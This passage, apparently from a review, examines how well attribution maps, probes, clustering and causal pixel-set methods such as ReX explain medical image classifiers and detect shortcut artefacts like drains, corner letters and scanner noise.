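Better baselines cannot remove every ambiguity. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output for the image and the average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

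Suppose that the only feature is the brightness of a corner letter, which is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the baseline is black. Completeness then forces the attribution to equal the output at 0.8 minus the output at 0. Four classifiers could behave as follows:

| Output as the letter gets brighter | Attribution | Effect of a slight change near 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 0 to 1 by brightness 0.5, then stays at 1 | 1 | None |
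| Rises steadily from 0 and reaches 1 at 0.8 | 1 | Output changes |
| Rises to 1 at 0.4, then falls and passes 0 at 0.8 | 0 | Output changes |
| Always 0 | 0 | None |

The attribution is the same for a classifier that ignores slight changes in the letter and one that responds to them. The theorem extends this result to many features under two assumptions. First, the baseline includes values outside the range of changes the user asks about, as a black baseline does here. Second, the possible classifiers include piecewise linear functions with a few pieces, which ordinary neural networks can represent.

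Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, under these assumptions, no rule based only on the attribution can be guaranteed to beat random guessing at determining whether the classifier responds to a feature. A rule that detects 90% of the classifiers that respond cannot be guaranteed to correctly identify more than 10% of those that do not. The theorem does not prove that SHAP fails on every trained network, because training might produce only well-behaved ones. It also does not apply to the input gradient when the changes are small enough, because the gradient measures this local response.

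In the one-letter example, the attribution equals the effect of erasing the letter, because erasing it returns the image to the baseline. When several features interact, a feature's attribution may not match the effect of removing it. SHAP can attribute half of the change in output from the baseline to a drain, even if removing only the drain leaves the output unchanged.

Bilodeau and colleagues then tested real networks on five tabular datasets and three small-image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions had identified the features with a large effect. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every test. Simpler methods, including the input gradient, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images. The image tests treated single pixels as features, so we can learn little from them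 about larger objects such as letters.

The theorem does not rule out changing the image and running the classifier again. Suppose the output never changes by more than the feature does, and the user wants to detect an effect of 0.01 from changes of up to 0.05. Under a formula derived by Bilodeau and colleagues, five random trials on one pixel have at least a 92% chance of detecting such an effect. For ten pixels that can change independently, they estimate that a 90% chance requires about 20,000 trials. Trying every pattern on a whole image is therefore impractical, but testing whether one specific letter matters takes only two runs, one with the letter and one without.

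*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit, which applies when features are correlated. If a drain and a letter always appear together in the training data, one training run may produce a network that relies more on the drain, and another an equally accurate network that relies more on the letter. A faithful ranking must put a different feature first for each network, so no ranking that always puts one feature above the other can be both faithful and stable across training runs. One particular network can still be explained faithfully, but a hospital cannot assume that the explanation will hold after the vendor retrains it.

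### Narrow questions

Defenders of attribution maps can reply that these results concern broad claims about what maps reveal, and that a map can still be useful for a narrow question on which it has been tested. Some of the critics' own evidence supports this. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that maps can help confirm that a classifier relies on a visible artefact if the user already suspects that artefact, examines images that contain it, and computes the map for the class the artefact accompanied in training. Sun and colleagues recommend SHAP for checking ordinary classifiers, based on its results with known artefacts.

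A hospital worried about corner letters could train some networks to rely on them and others to ignore them, then measure how often SHAP maps distinguish the two. The result would apply to corner letters in similar networks, but not to scanner noise. But once the hospital suspects the letter, erasing it and running the classifier again is a more direct test. Maps are more useful when there are too many objects to erase one by one, or when an object such as a pacemaker is hard to erase without damaging the rest of the image.

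## Finding artefacts across a dataset and inside the network

A hospital can test whether a corner letter affects predictions by erasing it, but it must first suspect the letter, and one patient's attribution map is weak grounds for suspecting it. A highlight over the letter might come from a peculiarity of that X-ray or from the network's random starting weights. Even an accurate map describes only one prediction, so it doesn't show how many patients' predictions the letter affects. To find artefacts across a dataset, researchers combine the maps of many patients, group images or internal features that the network uses in similar ways, or examine the network's layers directly.

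### Combining attribution maps

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* introduced OSCAR in December 2025, a method that tests whether a classifier relies on the same parts of the image as a network trained to recognise a suspected shortcut. In the experiments, the shortcut was the patient's sex, not a tube or a marker. One classifier learned to detect fluid around the lungs from 10,000 X-rays: 4,975 of women with fluid, 4,975 of men without it, and only 25 each of women without fluid and men with it.

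OSCAR needs two more networks, both trained on X-rays in which fluid was equally common in both sexes. The baseline network detects fluid, and the attribute network recognises the patient's sex. The procedure is then:

1. Compute an attribution map for every test image and each of the three networks, divide it into regions, such as the squares of a grid, and average the attribution in each region.
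2. Rank the regions within each image, with 1 for the most important.
3. Take each region's median rank over all test images, which gives every network one profile of the regions it usually favours.
4. Use linear regression to predict the audited classifier's profile from the baseline's, and keep the residuals, the differences between the real and predicted ranks. Do the same for the attribute network.
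5. Correlate the two sets of residuals.

The result is a partial correlation, which runs from −1 to 1:

ρ = Σ aᵣsᵣ/(n − 1), with the sum taken over the n regions

Here aᵣ and sᵣ are the standardised residuals of region r for the audited classifier and the attribute network, which recognises sex. A score near 1 means that wherever the classifier departs from the baseline, it moves towards the attribute network's ranking. The baseline is necessary because fluid and sex may be visible in the same places. On chest X-rays, the plain correlation between the classifier and the attribute network hardly changed when the researchers balanced the training data.

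The products aᵣsᵣ also form a map of the regions that contribute most to the score. For example, if the baseline predicts rank 150 for a corner but both other networks rank it about 30th, both residuals are strongly negative, so their product is positive and the corner raises the score. But the product is also positive if both networks rank a region much lower than predicted, so a bright region on the map can be one that neither network relies on much.

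With the skewed training data, the partial correlation on chest X-rays was between 0.90 and 0.92 for ResNet-50 and between 0.76 and 0.80 for InceptionV3. For a classifier of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, it was 0.89. The partial correlation fell towards zero as the researchers added X-rays that broke the link between sex and fluid, so it follows the strength of that link in the training data.

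On chest X-rays, the maps were less useful than the scores. The researchers reduced the weight of the implicated regions inside the trained networks. Worst-group accuracy, meaning accuracy in whichever combination of sex and diagnosis did worst, rose only from 25.9% to 30.3% for ResNet-50 and fell from 34.6% to 33.4% for InceptionV3. When the task was to recognise hair colour in photographs of faces, the same correction raised ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 20.8% to 74.8%. The cues for sex may be more spread out in an X-ray, for example in the shadow of breast tissue, and they overlap with the regions where fluid appears.

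OSCAR compares regions by their position, so the images have to be aligned. This should work better for a corner letter than for a drain, which can enter on either side of the chest. The user also has to name the suspected artefact and have labels for it to train the attribute network. Rare artefacts are easy to miss because OSCAR uses a median, which a pacemaker present in 5% of X-rays can hardly change.

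In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) addressed rare artefacts by doing the calculation separately for each image and sorting the resulting maps into eight recurring patterns. On chest X-rays, the shortcut regions lay around the breast shadow or low in the image, outside the lungs. They measured each pattern's error rate on half of the test images and used it to rank the other half by risk. The riskiest fifth of that half contained well over a fifth of its errors, so the patterns can help a hospital choose which images to inspect.

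### Grouping images and grouping features

Clustering can reveal an artefact that nobody has already named. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) used layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that divides the output among the features of each layer in turn, back to the pixels. For a given layer, this produces a table with one row per image and one column per feature. Each entry is the feature's contribution to that image's prediction.

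Comparing the rows groups images for which the network used a similar mix of features, while comparing the columns groups features that the network used on the same images. In either case, a group far from the others may reflect an artefact or a rare but valid sign of disease, so an expert has to look at it.

The row comparison found rulers in photographs of melanomas, plasters in photographs of benign moles, and pacemakers in X-rays of enlarged hearts. Grouping the pixel maps worked only for artefacts that appear in the same place across images. The black circle around a microscope's field of view formed a clear group, but photographs with rulers did not group together until Pahde and colleagues compared internal features instead.

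In one experiment, comparing images revealed the artefact, but comparing features did not. Pahde and colleagues brightened 10% of the X-rays that showed an enlarged heart, and the classifiers learned the brightness as a shortcut. When they then brightened every test image, the share of normal hearts classified as enlarged rose from 7% to 58% for VGG16 and from 12% to 97% for a vision transformer. In both networks, the brightened X-rays formed an obvious separate group, but no unusual group of features appeared.

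People interpret a feature by looking at the images in which it contributed most, where a slight increase in brightness is easy to overlook. Another method, which looks for typical combinations of features behind a diagnosis, did pick out the brightened X-rays. This led to two VGG16 features that contributed heavily in those images, though neither had looked unusual on its own.

The opposite happened when Pahde and colleagues added noise to half of the electrocardiograms with one diagnosis (electrocardiograms record the heart's electrical activity). The features that responded to the noise stood out, but the noisy recordings were too common to do so. A search for unusual images can therefore miss a shortcut because so many images contain it.

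### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on the output of one layer while the network stays fixed. It reduces each feature to a single number, usually its average over all positions, and computes a probability p from a weighted sum of these numbers. If the probe predicts something well, the layer contains that information in a form recoverable by a weighted sum.

Pahde and colleagues trained such detectors to recognise artefacts, using each feature's maximum instead of its average. In VGG16, their AUCs were:

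| Convolutional layer | Pacemaker | Added brightness |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 13 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Extra brightness is visible in every small patch of an X-ray, so an early layer can detect it. Recognising a pacemaker probably requires the wider receptive fields of later layers.

Probes can also predict the disease. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland and colleagues attached disease probes at several depths and measured each probe's confidence as |p − 0.5|, which is 0 for complete uncertainty and 0.5 for certainty. Noise spread over the image made the probes overconfident in early layers, while a small square made them overconfident only in later layers.

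In August 2026, Pedersen and colleagues looked for the same pattern with real artefacts. They attached 17 probes to MedCLIP's image encoder, a ResNet-50 whose weights they left unchanged, with one probe after each of its 16 building blocks and one at the end.

For pneumothorax in ChestX-ray14, confidence stayed low through the first 13 blocks, then rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 in patients with a pneumothorax but stayed below 0.25 in the others. Among people without the disease, confidence was higher in those with a drain. Pedersen and colleagues interpret this as the late pattern of a localised shortcut. The final probe's AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap than Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had found in an ordinary classifier.

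The evidence for a drain shortcut in these curves is weak. Confidence also rose late in pneumothorax patients who had no drain, so the probes may have been responding to the collapsed lung, which is also a local feature. The confidence measure also doesn't show which class the probe favoured, since probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75 both give a confidence of 0.25. Higher confidence in healthy people with drains could therefore mean that the probe was surer they were healthy.

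The drain labels were unreliable as well. Another network generated the labels for people without a pneumothorax, and three of the five images that Pedersen and colleagues inspected showed a drain despite being labelled "no drain". Five images are too few to estimate the error rate, but such errors make any comparison between the groups less reliable.

In the PadChest collection, they compared X-rays from two manufacturers' machines. The pneumothorax probes' confidence jumped at the third block, as expected if the probes were using scanner noise, but it jumped for both manufacturers. The test set had only four pneumothorax patients for one of the manufacturers. That manufacturer's images are also the ones with the "R" in the corner, so the curves don't show whether the probes used the letter or the noise, although a letter should appear late if it behaves like Boland and colleagues' square.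 When the probes predicted an enlarged heart instead, the curves for the two manufacturers were similar.

The layer where a probe first becomes confident is not necessarily the layer to repair, because the damage can be spread through the whole network. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy (2025) trained networks on clean and skewed sets of everyday images and measured how much each layer contributed to the loss of accuracy. Layers throughout the network contributed. Early layers mainly encoded the misleading features, while later layers mainly lost the useful ones.

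### Features labelled by an AI agent

A language model, rather than a person, can inspect the internal features, as in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (November 2026). The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of RAD-DINO, a network pretrained on chest X-rays. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's internal representation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, here 64 out of 12,288.

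They kept the 120 features that best separated X-rays with a pneumothorax from those without. An agent, Claude Opus 5.5, then scored each feature from 0 to 10. When asked about tubes, drains and lines, it gave 24 features a score of at least 8. When asked about any cue that is not itself evidence of a pneumothorax, it gave 38 features a score that high. These cues included drains, heart monitor leads, printed text, side markers and image borders.

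The researchers used the scores to change what a new classifier relied on. They compared X-rays in which the selected features were strong with X-rays in which they were weak, keeping the disease equally common in both groups. The average difference between the two groups' representations gave a direction v. They then trained a linear classifier on RAD-DINO's output with an added penalty:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × average of ν²

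The number ν measures how much the logit depends on v, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the simplest version, ν is w·v, where w is the classifier's weight vector. The penalty pushes ν towards zero, so the representation can still encode the drain without the drain affecting the diagnosis.

In the training data, all 576 patients with a pneumothorax had a drain and none of the 576 others did. After ordinary training, accuracy in the worst of the four combinations of disease and drain was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% after training on balanced data. Several versions of the penalty did at least as well as balanced training. The penalty worked better with eight directions than with one, perhaps because drains vary in position or because the agent had found several cues.

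Each combination had only 25 test patients, so 56.0% means 14 correct diagnoses, little better than chance. The procedure was also not fully independent of drain labels. The agent never saw them, but the researchers had used them to balance the 600 X-rays from which they computed the directions, and again to choose the training settings.

### Information that a classifier contains but does not use

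Combined maps, clusters and probes show only that information is present or correlated with the network's behaviour, so an artefact can appear in them even if erasing it would change no diagnosis. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) warns that the same limit applies to patient characteristics found in a network's representation.

OSCAR's developers showed the difference in their own classifiers. A probe on the final features of the ResNet-50 trained on skewed X-rays predicted the patient's sex with an AUC of 0.924. The AUC was 0.909 for the network trained on balanced X-rays, although that network was much more accurate in its worst group. Removing the direction that the probe used barely changed either network's predictions.

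The separation was even clearer in the shaping study's experiment with bird photographs, where the background perfectly predicted the species group during training. The penalties raised worst-group accuracy from 51.6% to at least 93%, but with some of them the original probe still detected the background almost perfectly.

Erasing the information and retraining the classifier is a stronger test, but its result can be ambiguous. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) removed age and sex from the features of several foundation models and retrained a simple classifier on what remained. In one collection of eye photographs, the AUC for glaucoma fell by up to 0.09. The classifier might have used age as a shortcut, or the erasure might have removed signs of glaucoma, because ageing and glaucoma both change the optic disc. The loss was no longer detectable in a comparison of 79 pairs of diseased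 and healthy eyes from people of similar age, which suggests that the classifier had used a shortcut. Erasing the "drain" direction could likewise remove some of the evidence for a pneumothorax, because drains are more common when the pneumothorax is large.

Achara and colleagues tested their maps by covering an eighth of each image. Covering the regions linked to the disease or other intended task usually lowered accuracy more than covering random regions. Covering the shortcut regions had weaker and inconsistent effects. It narrowed the accuracy gap between patient groups on chest X-rays but widened it on microscope images of lymph nodes. They do not consider these tests conclusive, because covering part of an image also makes it unlike the network's training images.

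## Causal explanations by sufficient and necessary pixels

Hana Chockler, David Kelly and other researchers, mostly at King's College London, define an explanation by whether a set of pixels is enough for the prediction on its own and whether the prediction changes without those pixels. Their definitions come from the theory of actual causality, which Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed to decide whether one particular event caused another. A high score on an attribution map, by contrast, does not show whether the diagnosis would change without the highlighted pixels.

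### Actual causality and pixel switches

By the simplest test, an event is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. This test fails when there is a backup. Chockler and Halpern, in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, use a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle, but Billy's would otherwise have shattered it a moment later, so the test wrongly rules out Suzy's throw as a cause.

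Halpern and Pearl describe a situation by variables and by equations that determine some variables from others. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and recalculates everything that depends on it. In the version of the theory used here, a set of events is an actual cause of an outcome under three conditions:

- The events and the outcome both happened.
- Changing the events would have prevented the outcome, possibly while some other variables are held at their actual values.
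- No smaller part of the set meets the second condition.

Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw was a cause.

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to a classifier by giving every pixel a switch. A pixel has its original value when its switch is on and the baseline value when it is off. The switches are the causes, and the effect is whether the classifier still gives the image its original class. The method only requires running the classifier on masked images, without access to its weights or gradients.

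The switches do not affect one another, and the model has no intermediate events like a rock hitting a bottle. Holding other variables fixed therefore makes no difference, and an actual cause is a minimal set of switches that changes the output. Which kind of set this gives depends on the starting image. A sufficient pixel set is a minimal set that restores the original class when revealed on a blank image, in which every pixel has the baseline value. A necessary set is a minimal set that changes the class when hidden in the full image. A set is minimal if no smaller part of it would pass the same test, although a different set with fewer pixels may also pass.

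Kelly and Chockler (2025) combine the two tests in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*. They define a complete explanation as a minimal set of pixels that is enough for the prediction on its own and whose removal from the full image changes the prediction. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Causal Identification of Sufficient, Contrastive and Complete Feature Sets in Image Classification*.

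### A classifier that accepts the lesion or the eye

Suppose a classifier of brain scans outputs "tumour" if a scan shows a lesion or an eye, and "no tumour" otherwise. One scan shows both. For simplicity, the lesion and the eye each count as one unit instead of many pixels.

The classifier predicts "tumour" when shown only the lesion on a blank background, and also when shown only the eye, so each is a sufficient set of pixels. Hiding either one in the full scan does not change the prediction, because the other remains. Hiding both changes it to "no tumour". The complete explanation therefore contains both the lesion and the eye.

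A unit's responsibility measures how much it contributes to a cause, and equals 1 divided by the number of units in the smallest cause that includes it. In the full scan, two units have to be hidden to change the diagnosis, so the lesion and the eye each have a responsibility of 1/2.

Chockler and colleagues also define a "sufficient responsibility", which starts from the blank image. In this example, revealing one unit is enough, so each has a sufficient responsibility of 1. If the classifier needed to see both the lesion and the eye, the two measures would swap values:

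| | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient sets | Lesion; eye | Lesion and eye together |
| Necessary sets | Lesion and eye together | Lesion; eye |
| Complete explanation | Lesion and eye | Lesion and eye |
| Responsibility, from the full image | 1/2 each | 1 each |
| Sufficient responsibility, from the blank image | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Occlusion score | 0 each | 1 each |
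| SHAP score | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |

Like the SHAP scores, the complete explanation is the same for both classifiers. The full list of sufficient sets differs between them, but a doctor who sees only one sufficient set, the lesion, would have no reason to suspect that the eye alone would have produced the same diagnosis.

### A marker that suppresses the diagnosis

A different classifier reports "tumour" only if it sees a lesion and no marker in the corner:

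| Visible parts | Output |
|---|---|
| Lesion and marker | No tumour |
| Lesion only | Tumour |
| Marker only | No tumour |
| Nothing | No tumour |

A patient's scan shows both the lesion and the marker, so the classifier misses the tumour. A sufficient set is the smallest set of pixels that must be revealed for the classifier to answer "no tumour". But the classifier already gives that answer for a blank image, so nothing has to be revealed. Chockler and colleagues note that in such cases the only sufficient set is empty. The explanation therefore doesn't identify the marker, even though erasing the marker would correct the diagnosis.

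Testing for necessity does identify the marker, because hiding it changes the output to "tumour". The marker also gives "no tumour" on its own, so it is a complete explanation by Kelly and Chockler's definition. The empty set is not a complete explanation, because hiding no pixels leaves the output unchanged. For a suspected false negative, the complete explanation is therefore more useful than the sufficient set.

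Neither helps with a scan that really is healthy. Hiding parts of it normally won't make a tumour appear, and hiding all of it produces the blank image, which the classifier also labels "no tumour". No set of pixels is therefore necessary, so there is no complete explanation. Kelly and Chockler argue that a complete explanation always exists, because the whole image would qualify if no smaller set did, but this assumes that the blank image has a different class from the scan. The classifier reported "no tumour" because something was absent, and hiding pixels cannot show what that was.

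### Explaining a negative result

Chockler and Halpern argue that the theory can still explain "no tumour" if the tests use many images instead of one. Roughly, a set of pixel values explains the result if the classifier is very likely to label images with those values "no tumour", and changing some of those values, perhaps along with other pixels, would change the label to "tumour".

Tumours are so rare in the general population that a single arbitrary pixel could pass the first test, because most scans would be classified as "no tumour" whatever that pixel's value. Chockler and Halpern therefore suggest calculating the probabilities from patients whom doctors suspect of having a tumour, and requiring those probabilities to be very close to 1. The explanation then has to cover all the likely tumour sites. A radiologist might similarly point to the most suspicious areas and explain why none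 of them is a tumour.

A simpler version uses a net of pixels. Suppose that tumours look bright on a scan and are at least 10 millimetres wide. Dark patches less than 10 millimetres apart across the brain would then leave no room for a tumour between them. The method depends on tumours having a distinctive brightness. Chockler and Halpern point out that it could not show that a photograph contains no cat, because cats come in many colours.

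Kelly, Chockler and Blake (2025), in *Explaining Negative Classifications of AI Models in Tumor Diagnosis*, developed a definition and an algorithm for such explanations and tried them on several medical datasets. Their tool, nito, computes a template from the classifier and the dataset, then projects it onto each new scan. Because the template is computed in advance, nito is fast but probably cannot reveal a marker that suppressed the diagnosis in one particular scan. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, also consider masking less informative for negative results, and instead alter the scan until the classifier reports a disease.

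### How ReX searches for a sufficient set

An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 2^50,176 possible subsets of pixels, far too many to test. Chockler and colleagues prove that checking whether a given set is a minimal sufficient set is co-NP-complete. A single smaller set that also works would disprove the claim, but there is no known method that can always confirm quickly that no such set exists. Their software, ReX, therefore looks for an approximate answer:

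1. **Partition.** Divide the image at random into four rectangles.
2. **Mask.** Run the classifier on every combination of visible and hidden rectangles. There are 15 ways to leave at least one visible, and one of these is the full image, so 14 remain to be tested.
3. **Share responsibility.** For each rectangle, find the smallest number k of other rectangles that must be hidden before hiding this one changes the class. Its responsibility is 1/(k + 1), or 0 if hiding it never matters.
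4. **Refine.** Divide the rectangles that have responsibility into four again. If two are needed together, keep one visible while dividing the other. Stop when a rectangle has fewer than 10 pixels or when all four have the same responsibility.
5. **Repeat.** Start again with a new random partition, 20 times by default. Spread each rectangle's responsibility evenly over its pixels and combine the results into a map.
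6. **Extract.** Reveal pixels on a blank image, from the highest responsibility to the lowest, until the original class returns.

In the lesion-or-eye example, suppose the lesion and the eye are in different rectangles. Of the 15 combinations, 12 include at least one of these two rectangles and produce "tumour". The lesion's rectangle becomes decisive only when the eye's is hidden, and vice versa, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. The other two rectangles have a responsibility of 0.

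The paper is inconsistent about which kind of responsibility ReX computes. Its formal definition starts from the blank image, but its description of the algorithm, which step 3 is based on, starts from the full image. In another passage, two rectangles that are both needed have a responsibility of 0.5 each, which fits the definition but not the algorithm. The difference affects the order in which ReX reveals pixels, but not whether the final set is sufficient, because ReX checks sufficiency by running the classifier.

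The number of runs is at most proportional to 2^s × n × N, where s is the number of parts in each partition, n the number of pixels and N the number of starting partitions. For a 224 by 224 image with the default settings, that product is about 16 million. In practice the search stops far earlier, and explaining a ResNet-50 prediction took about 6 seconds.

The final set is sufficient but may not be minimal. By default, ReX refines only the smallest combination of rectangles that keeps the class, so in the example one repetition might refine the lesion and another the eye. The combined map would give responsibility to both, and the extraction step could reveal some pixels of the eye before enough of the lesion. Those eye pixels would remain in the set even if the lesion pixels alone were sufficient.

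ReX also assumes that important pixels lie in important rectangles. Chockler and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail, especially in adversarial images, though they saw no such failures in practice. A faint perturbation spread over the background might change the prediction only when all of it is visible. Hiding any of the four rectangles would then undo the change, so all four would have the same responsibility and the search would stop without narrowing the location further.

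### Results on everyday photographs

Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with up to eight other methods on four collections of everyday photographs. One of these was LIME, which hides random combinations of image segments and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the classifier's outputs. The researchers ranked the pixels by each method and applied ReX's extraction step to every ranking. On photographs from ImageNet, the average share of the image needed to restore the original class was:

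| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 33.6% | 6.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 40.6% | 47.1% | 34.1% |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 54.8% | 43.6% |

ReX needed the fewest pixels for all three networks. Size is a reasonable measure of a sufficient set, but it favours ReX, the only method designed to find such sets. For the vision transformer, ReX's explanations covered 14% to 22% of the image, depending on the collection, so the paper's summary figure of 3% to 5% does not apply to that network.

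In another test, closer to the problem of artefacts, Chockler and colleagues covered part of each photograph with a patch, placed so that the predicted class stayed the same. For ResNet-50, on average 97% of ReX's explanation lay outside the patch, compared with 85% for Grad-CAM and 92% for KernelSHAP. ReX therefore rarely included an object that had not changed the prediction, but the test does not measure how often ReX finds an object that did change it.

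ReX did not always agree best with human outlines of the main object. For ResNet-50, 64% of ReX's explanation fell inside the outlines in one collection, twice Grad-CAM's share. In another collection, Grad-CAM was slightly ahead, with 67% to ReX's 62%.

Several photographs had more than one sufficient set, including a picture of a starfish with four in different places. In a picture of a bus, the rear tyre was enough on its own, while the front tyre needed a small piece of the rear one as well. Chockler and colleagues use such cases to criticise a common test of attribution maps, which removes the highest-ranked pixels first and scores a map higher if the classifier's confidence falls quickly. If the starfish can be recognised from any of four areas, confidence should fall slowly even when the map is accurate.

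### Sufficient on a blank background

A sufficient set restores the class on a blank background, but may not when other parts of the image are visible. Kelly and Chockler found a small sufficient set for "ladybug" in a photograph that ResNet-50 correctly classified as "ladybug". When they revealed a few more pixels of the photograph (10 in one passage of the paper and 20 in another), the class changed to "newt".

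Similarly, a lesion that is enough for a classifier to predict "tumour" on a blank background might not be enough when a marker is also visible. Kelly and Chockler therefore define a stronger kind of sufficient set, which must preserve the predicted class under many different maskings of the remaining pixels. Checking every possible masking is impractical, so their algorithm tests only some.

A classifier can also be much less confident on a sufficient set than on the full image. ResNet-50 classified one photograph as a washbasin with a confidence of 0.60. On the sufficient set, its confidence was only 0.04, although washbasin was still the top class. On the complete explanation, its confidence was about 0.76, higher than on the full image, so some of the remaining pixels must have lowered it.

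Matching the original confidence required 82% of that photograph. Across all the photographs and networks, it required an average of about 53% of the image with ReX's ranking, 54% with LIME's and 59% with Grad-CAM's. Kelly and Chockler call the extra pixels adjustment pixels. These could include a corner letter that lowers the logit without changing the diagnosis, in which case both the sufficient set and the complete explanation would omit it. The adjustment pixels may be worth examining when an image has a small margin, because a similar letter could change another patient's diagnosis.

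### Brain scans and eyeballs

In *MRxaI*, Blake, Chockler and colleagues (2023) compared ReX with four other methods on a ResNet-50 classifier that detects tumours in slices of brain MRI scans. The slices came from 110 patients with low-grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour. They used only the roughly 1,250 slices in which the classifier had correctly detected a tumour. They left out negative results because there was no clear definition of an explanation for them.

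They extracted a set of pixels sufficient for "tumour" from each method and compared it with a radiologist's outline using the Dice coefficient. This is twice the area of overlap divided by the sum of the two areas, so 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Average Dice coefficient | Average number of separate areas |
|---|---|---|
| ReX | 0.42 | 1.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.33 | 9.1 |
| SHAP | 0.27 | 12.0 |
| LIME | 0.16 | 2.4 |
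| RISE | 0.10 | 2.6 |

The differences are partly due to the settings. Each RISE mask hid only about a tenth of the image, and the classifier still classified 77% of the masked images as showing a tumour, so RISE had few changed diagnoses to use. ReX used a version of the extraction step that places a square over the area with the highest responsibility and moves or enlarges it until the diagnosis returns. This tends to produce a single area, sometimes with straight edges that have no anatomical meaning. Blake, Kelly and colleagues (2024) describe ReX's results as on par with Grad-CAM's in *Explainable AI for the Classification of Brain MRIs*.

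Blake and colleagues also report that the classifier treated eyeballs as signs of cancer, which affected ReX's explanations. They suspect that the sharp changes in brightness around the eyes resemble those around tumours. Every slice in the comparison showed a tumour that the classifier had detected, so any explanation located on an eyeball was for a correct diagnosis, as in the case CHAI's essay describes. Such an explanation would score zero for overlap with the radiologist's outline, even if it accurately described the classifier.

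When a sufficient set lies on the eyeball, the eye on a blank background is enough for the classifier to predict "tumour". This does not show that the classifier ignored the tumour, which might also have been sufficient, or that an eye always produces this diagnosis. Some healthy slices presumably show eyes too, and the classifier's accuracy was about 91%, so it cannot have reported a tumour in many of them. The blank background may therefore have contributed, as it did for the ladybug. Hiding only the eye in the full slice would show whether the diagnosis depended on the eye.

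### Baseline values in stroke scans

In *3D ReX*, Navaratnarajah, Martin and colleagues (2025) extended the method to whole brain scans. They trained a network on scans of 655 stroke patients and 581 healthy people, and it classified 97% of the test scans correctly. Halving a scan along all three dimensions would give eight parts and up to 256 combinations, so they halved it along two randomly chosen dimensions, which gives four parts.

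For the same network, the location of the supposed cause of the diagnosis depended on which of three baseline values was used. Zero produced explanations close to the stroke lesion. Patches from a healthy person's scan produced explanations in other parts of the brain, and the average brightness of the stroke patients' scans produced no interpretable explanation.

These answers can all be correct because the question changes with the baseline. The zero baseline shows which tissue is enough for "stroke" when the rest of the scan is replaced with a value unlike normal tissue. The healthy baseline shows which tissue is enough when it is surrounded by healthy brain. Navaratnarajah and colleagues suggest that the second result may reveal a wider set of brain regions on which the network relies, and perhaps new biological insights.

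Another possible explanation is that the network learned a shortcut. The stroke patients' scans came from one collection and all or nearly all of the healthy people's from another, so the network could have learned to recognise the scanner or the processing. The researchers aligned the scans to a common template and removed the skull, which reduces differences in position but not necessarily in noise or texture. A piece of tissue far from the lesion might then be enough for the network to predict "stroke" because its noise or texture is typical of the stroke collection. Testing the network on stroke patients and healthy people scanned on the same machine would help distinguish the two explanations. The paper reports results for only one patient.

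### Comparison with SHAP and LIME

ReX, SHAP and LIME all intervene on the input by hiding parts of the image and running the classifier again, so if the output changes, the intervention caused it. Yet researchers who use ReX often present it as causal, in contrast to methods such as SHAP and LIME. Navaratnarajah and colleagues, for example, call 3D ReX the first causality-based tool of its kind for three-dimensional models.

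SHAP and LIME use the results to give each region a score, while ReX also extracts a small set of pixels that is enough to keep the predicted class. Anyone with access to the classifier can check this set by hiding all other pixels with the same baseline and running the classifier once, whereas a SHAP score has no equally simple test. This advantage does not depend on ReX's own pixel ranking, because Kelly and Chockler also found sufficient sets and complete explanations using the rankings from LIME and Grad-CAM, although the sufficient sets were usually larger.

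The definition of a sufficient set doesn't require a theory of causality either. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) used almost the same definition: a minimal set of pixels that keeps the classifier's confidence above a chosen threshold when all other pixels are replaced by the average pixel value. The theory of actual causality adds a precise vocabulary and proofs, but its treatment of backup causes, such as Billy's rock, isn't needed when every pixel switch acts directly on the output. Chockler and Halpern point out that Mothilal and colleagues had already used a version of Halpern's definition of explanation to analyse SHAP and LIME.

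The assumption that pixels are independent is disputed. Chockler and Halpern wrote that it is generally untrue in practice, because pixels that show a cat's ear are related to pixels below them that show its eye. Chockler and colleagues later defended the assumption, arguing that covering the ear in an image file does not change the pixels of the eye. This defence is sound for questions about how a classifier responds to an edited file, but not for questions about what a scan would have looked like if the patient had no tumour. As Blake and colleagues note, a tumour can distort the brain's fluid-filled spaces some distance away, and masking the tumour does not restore their shape.

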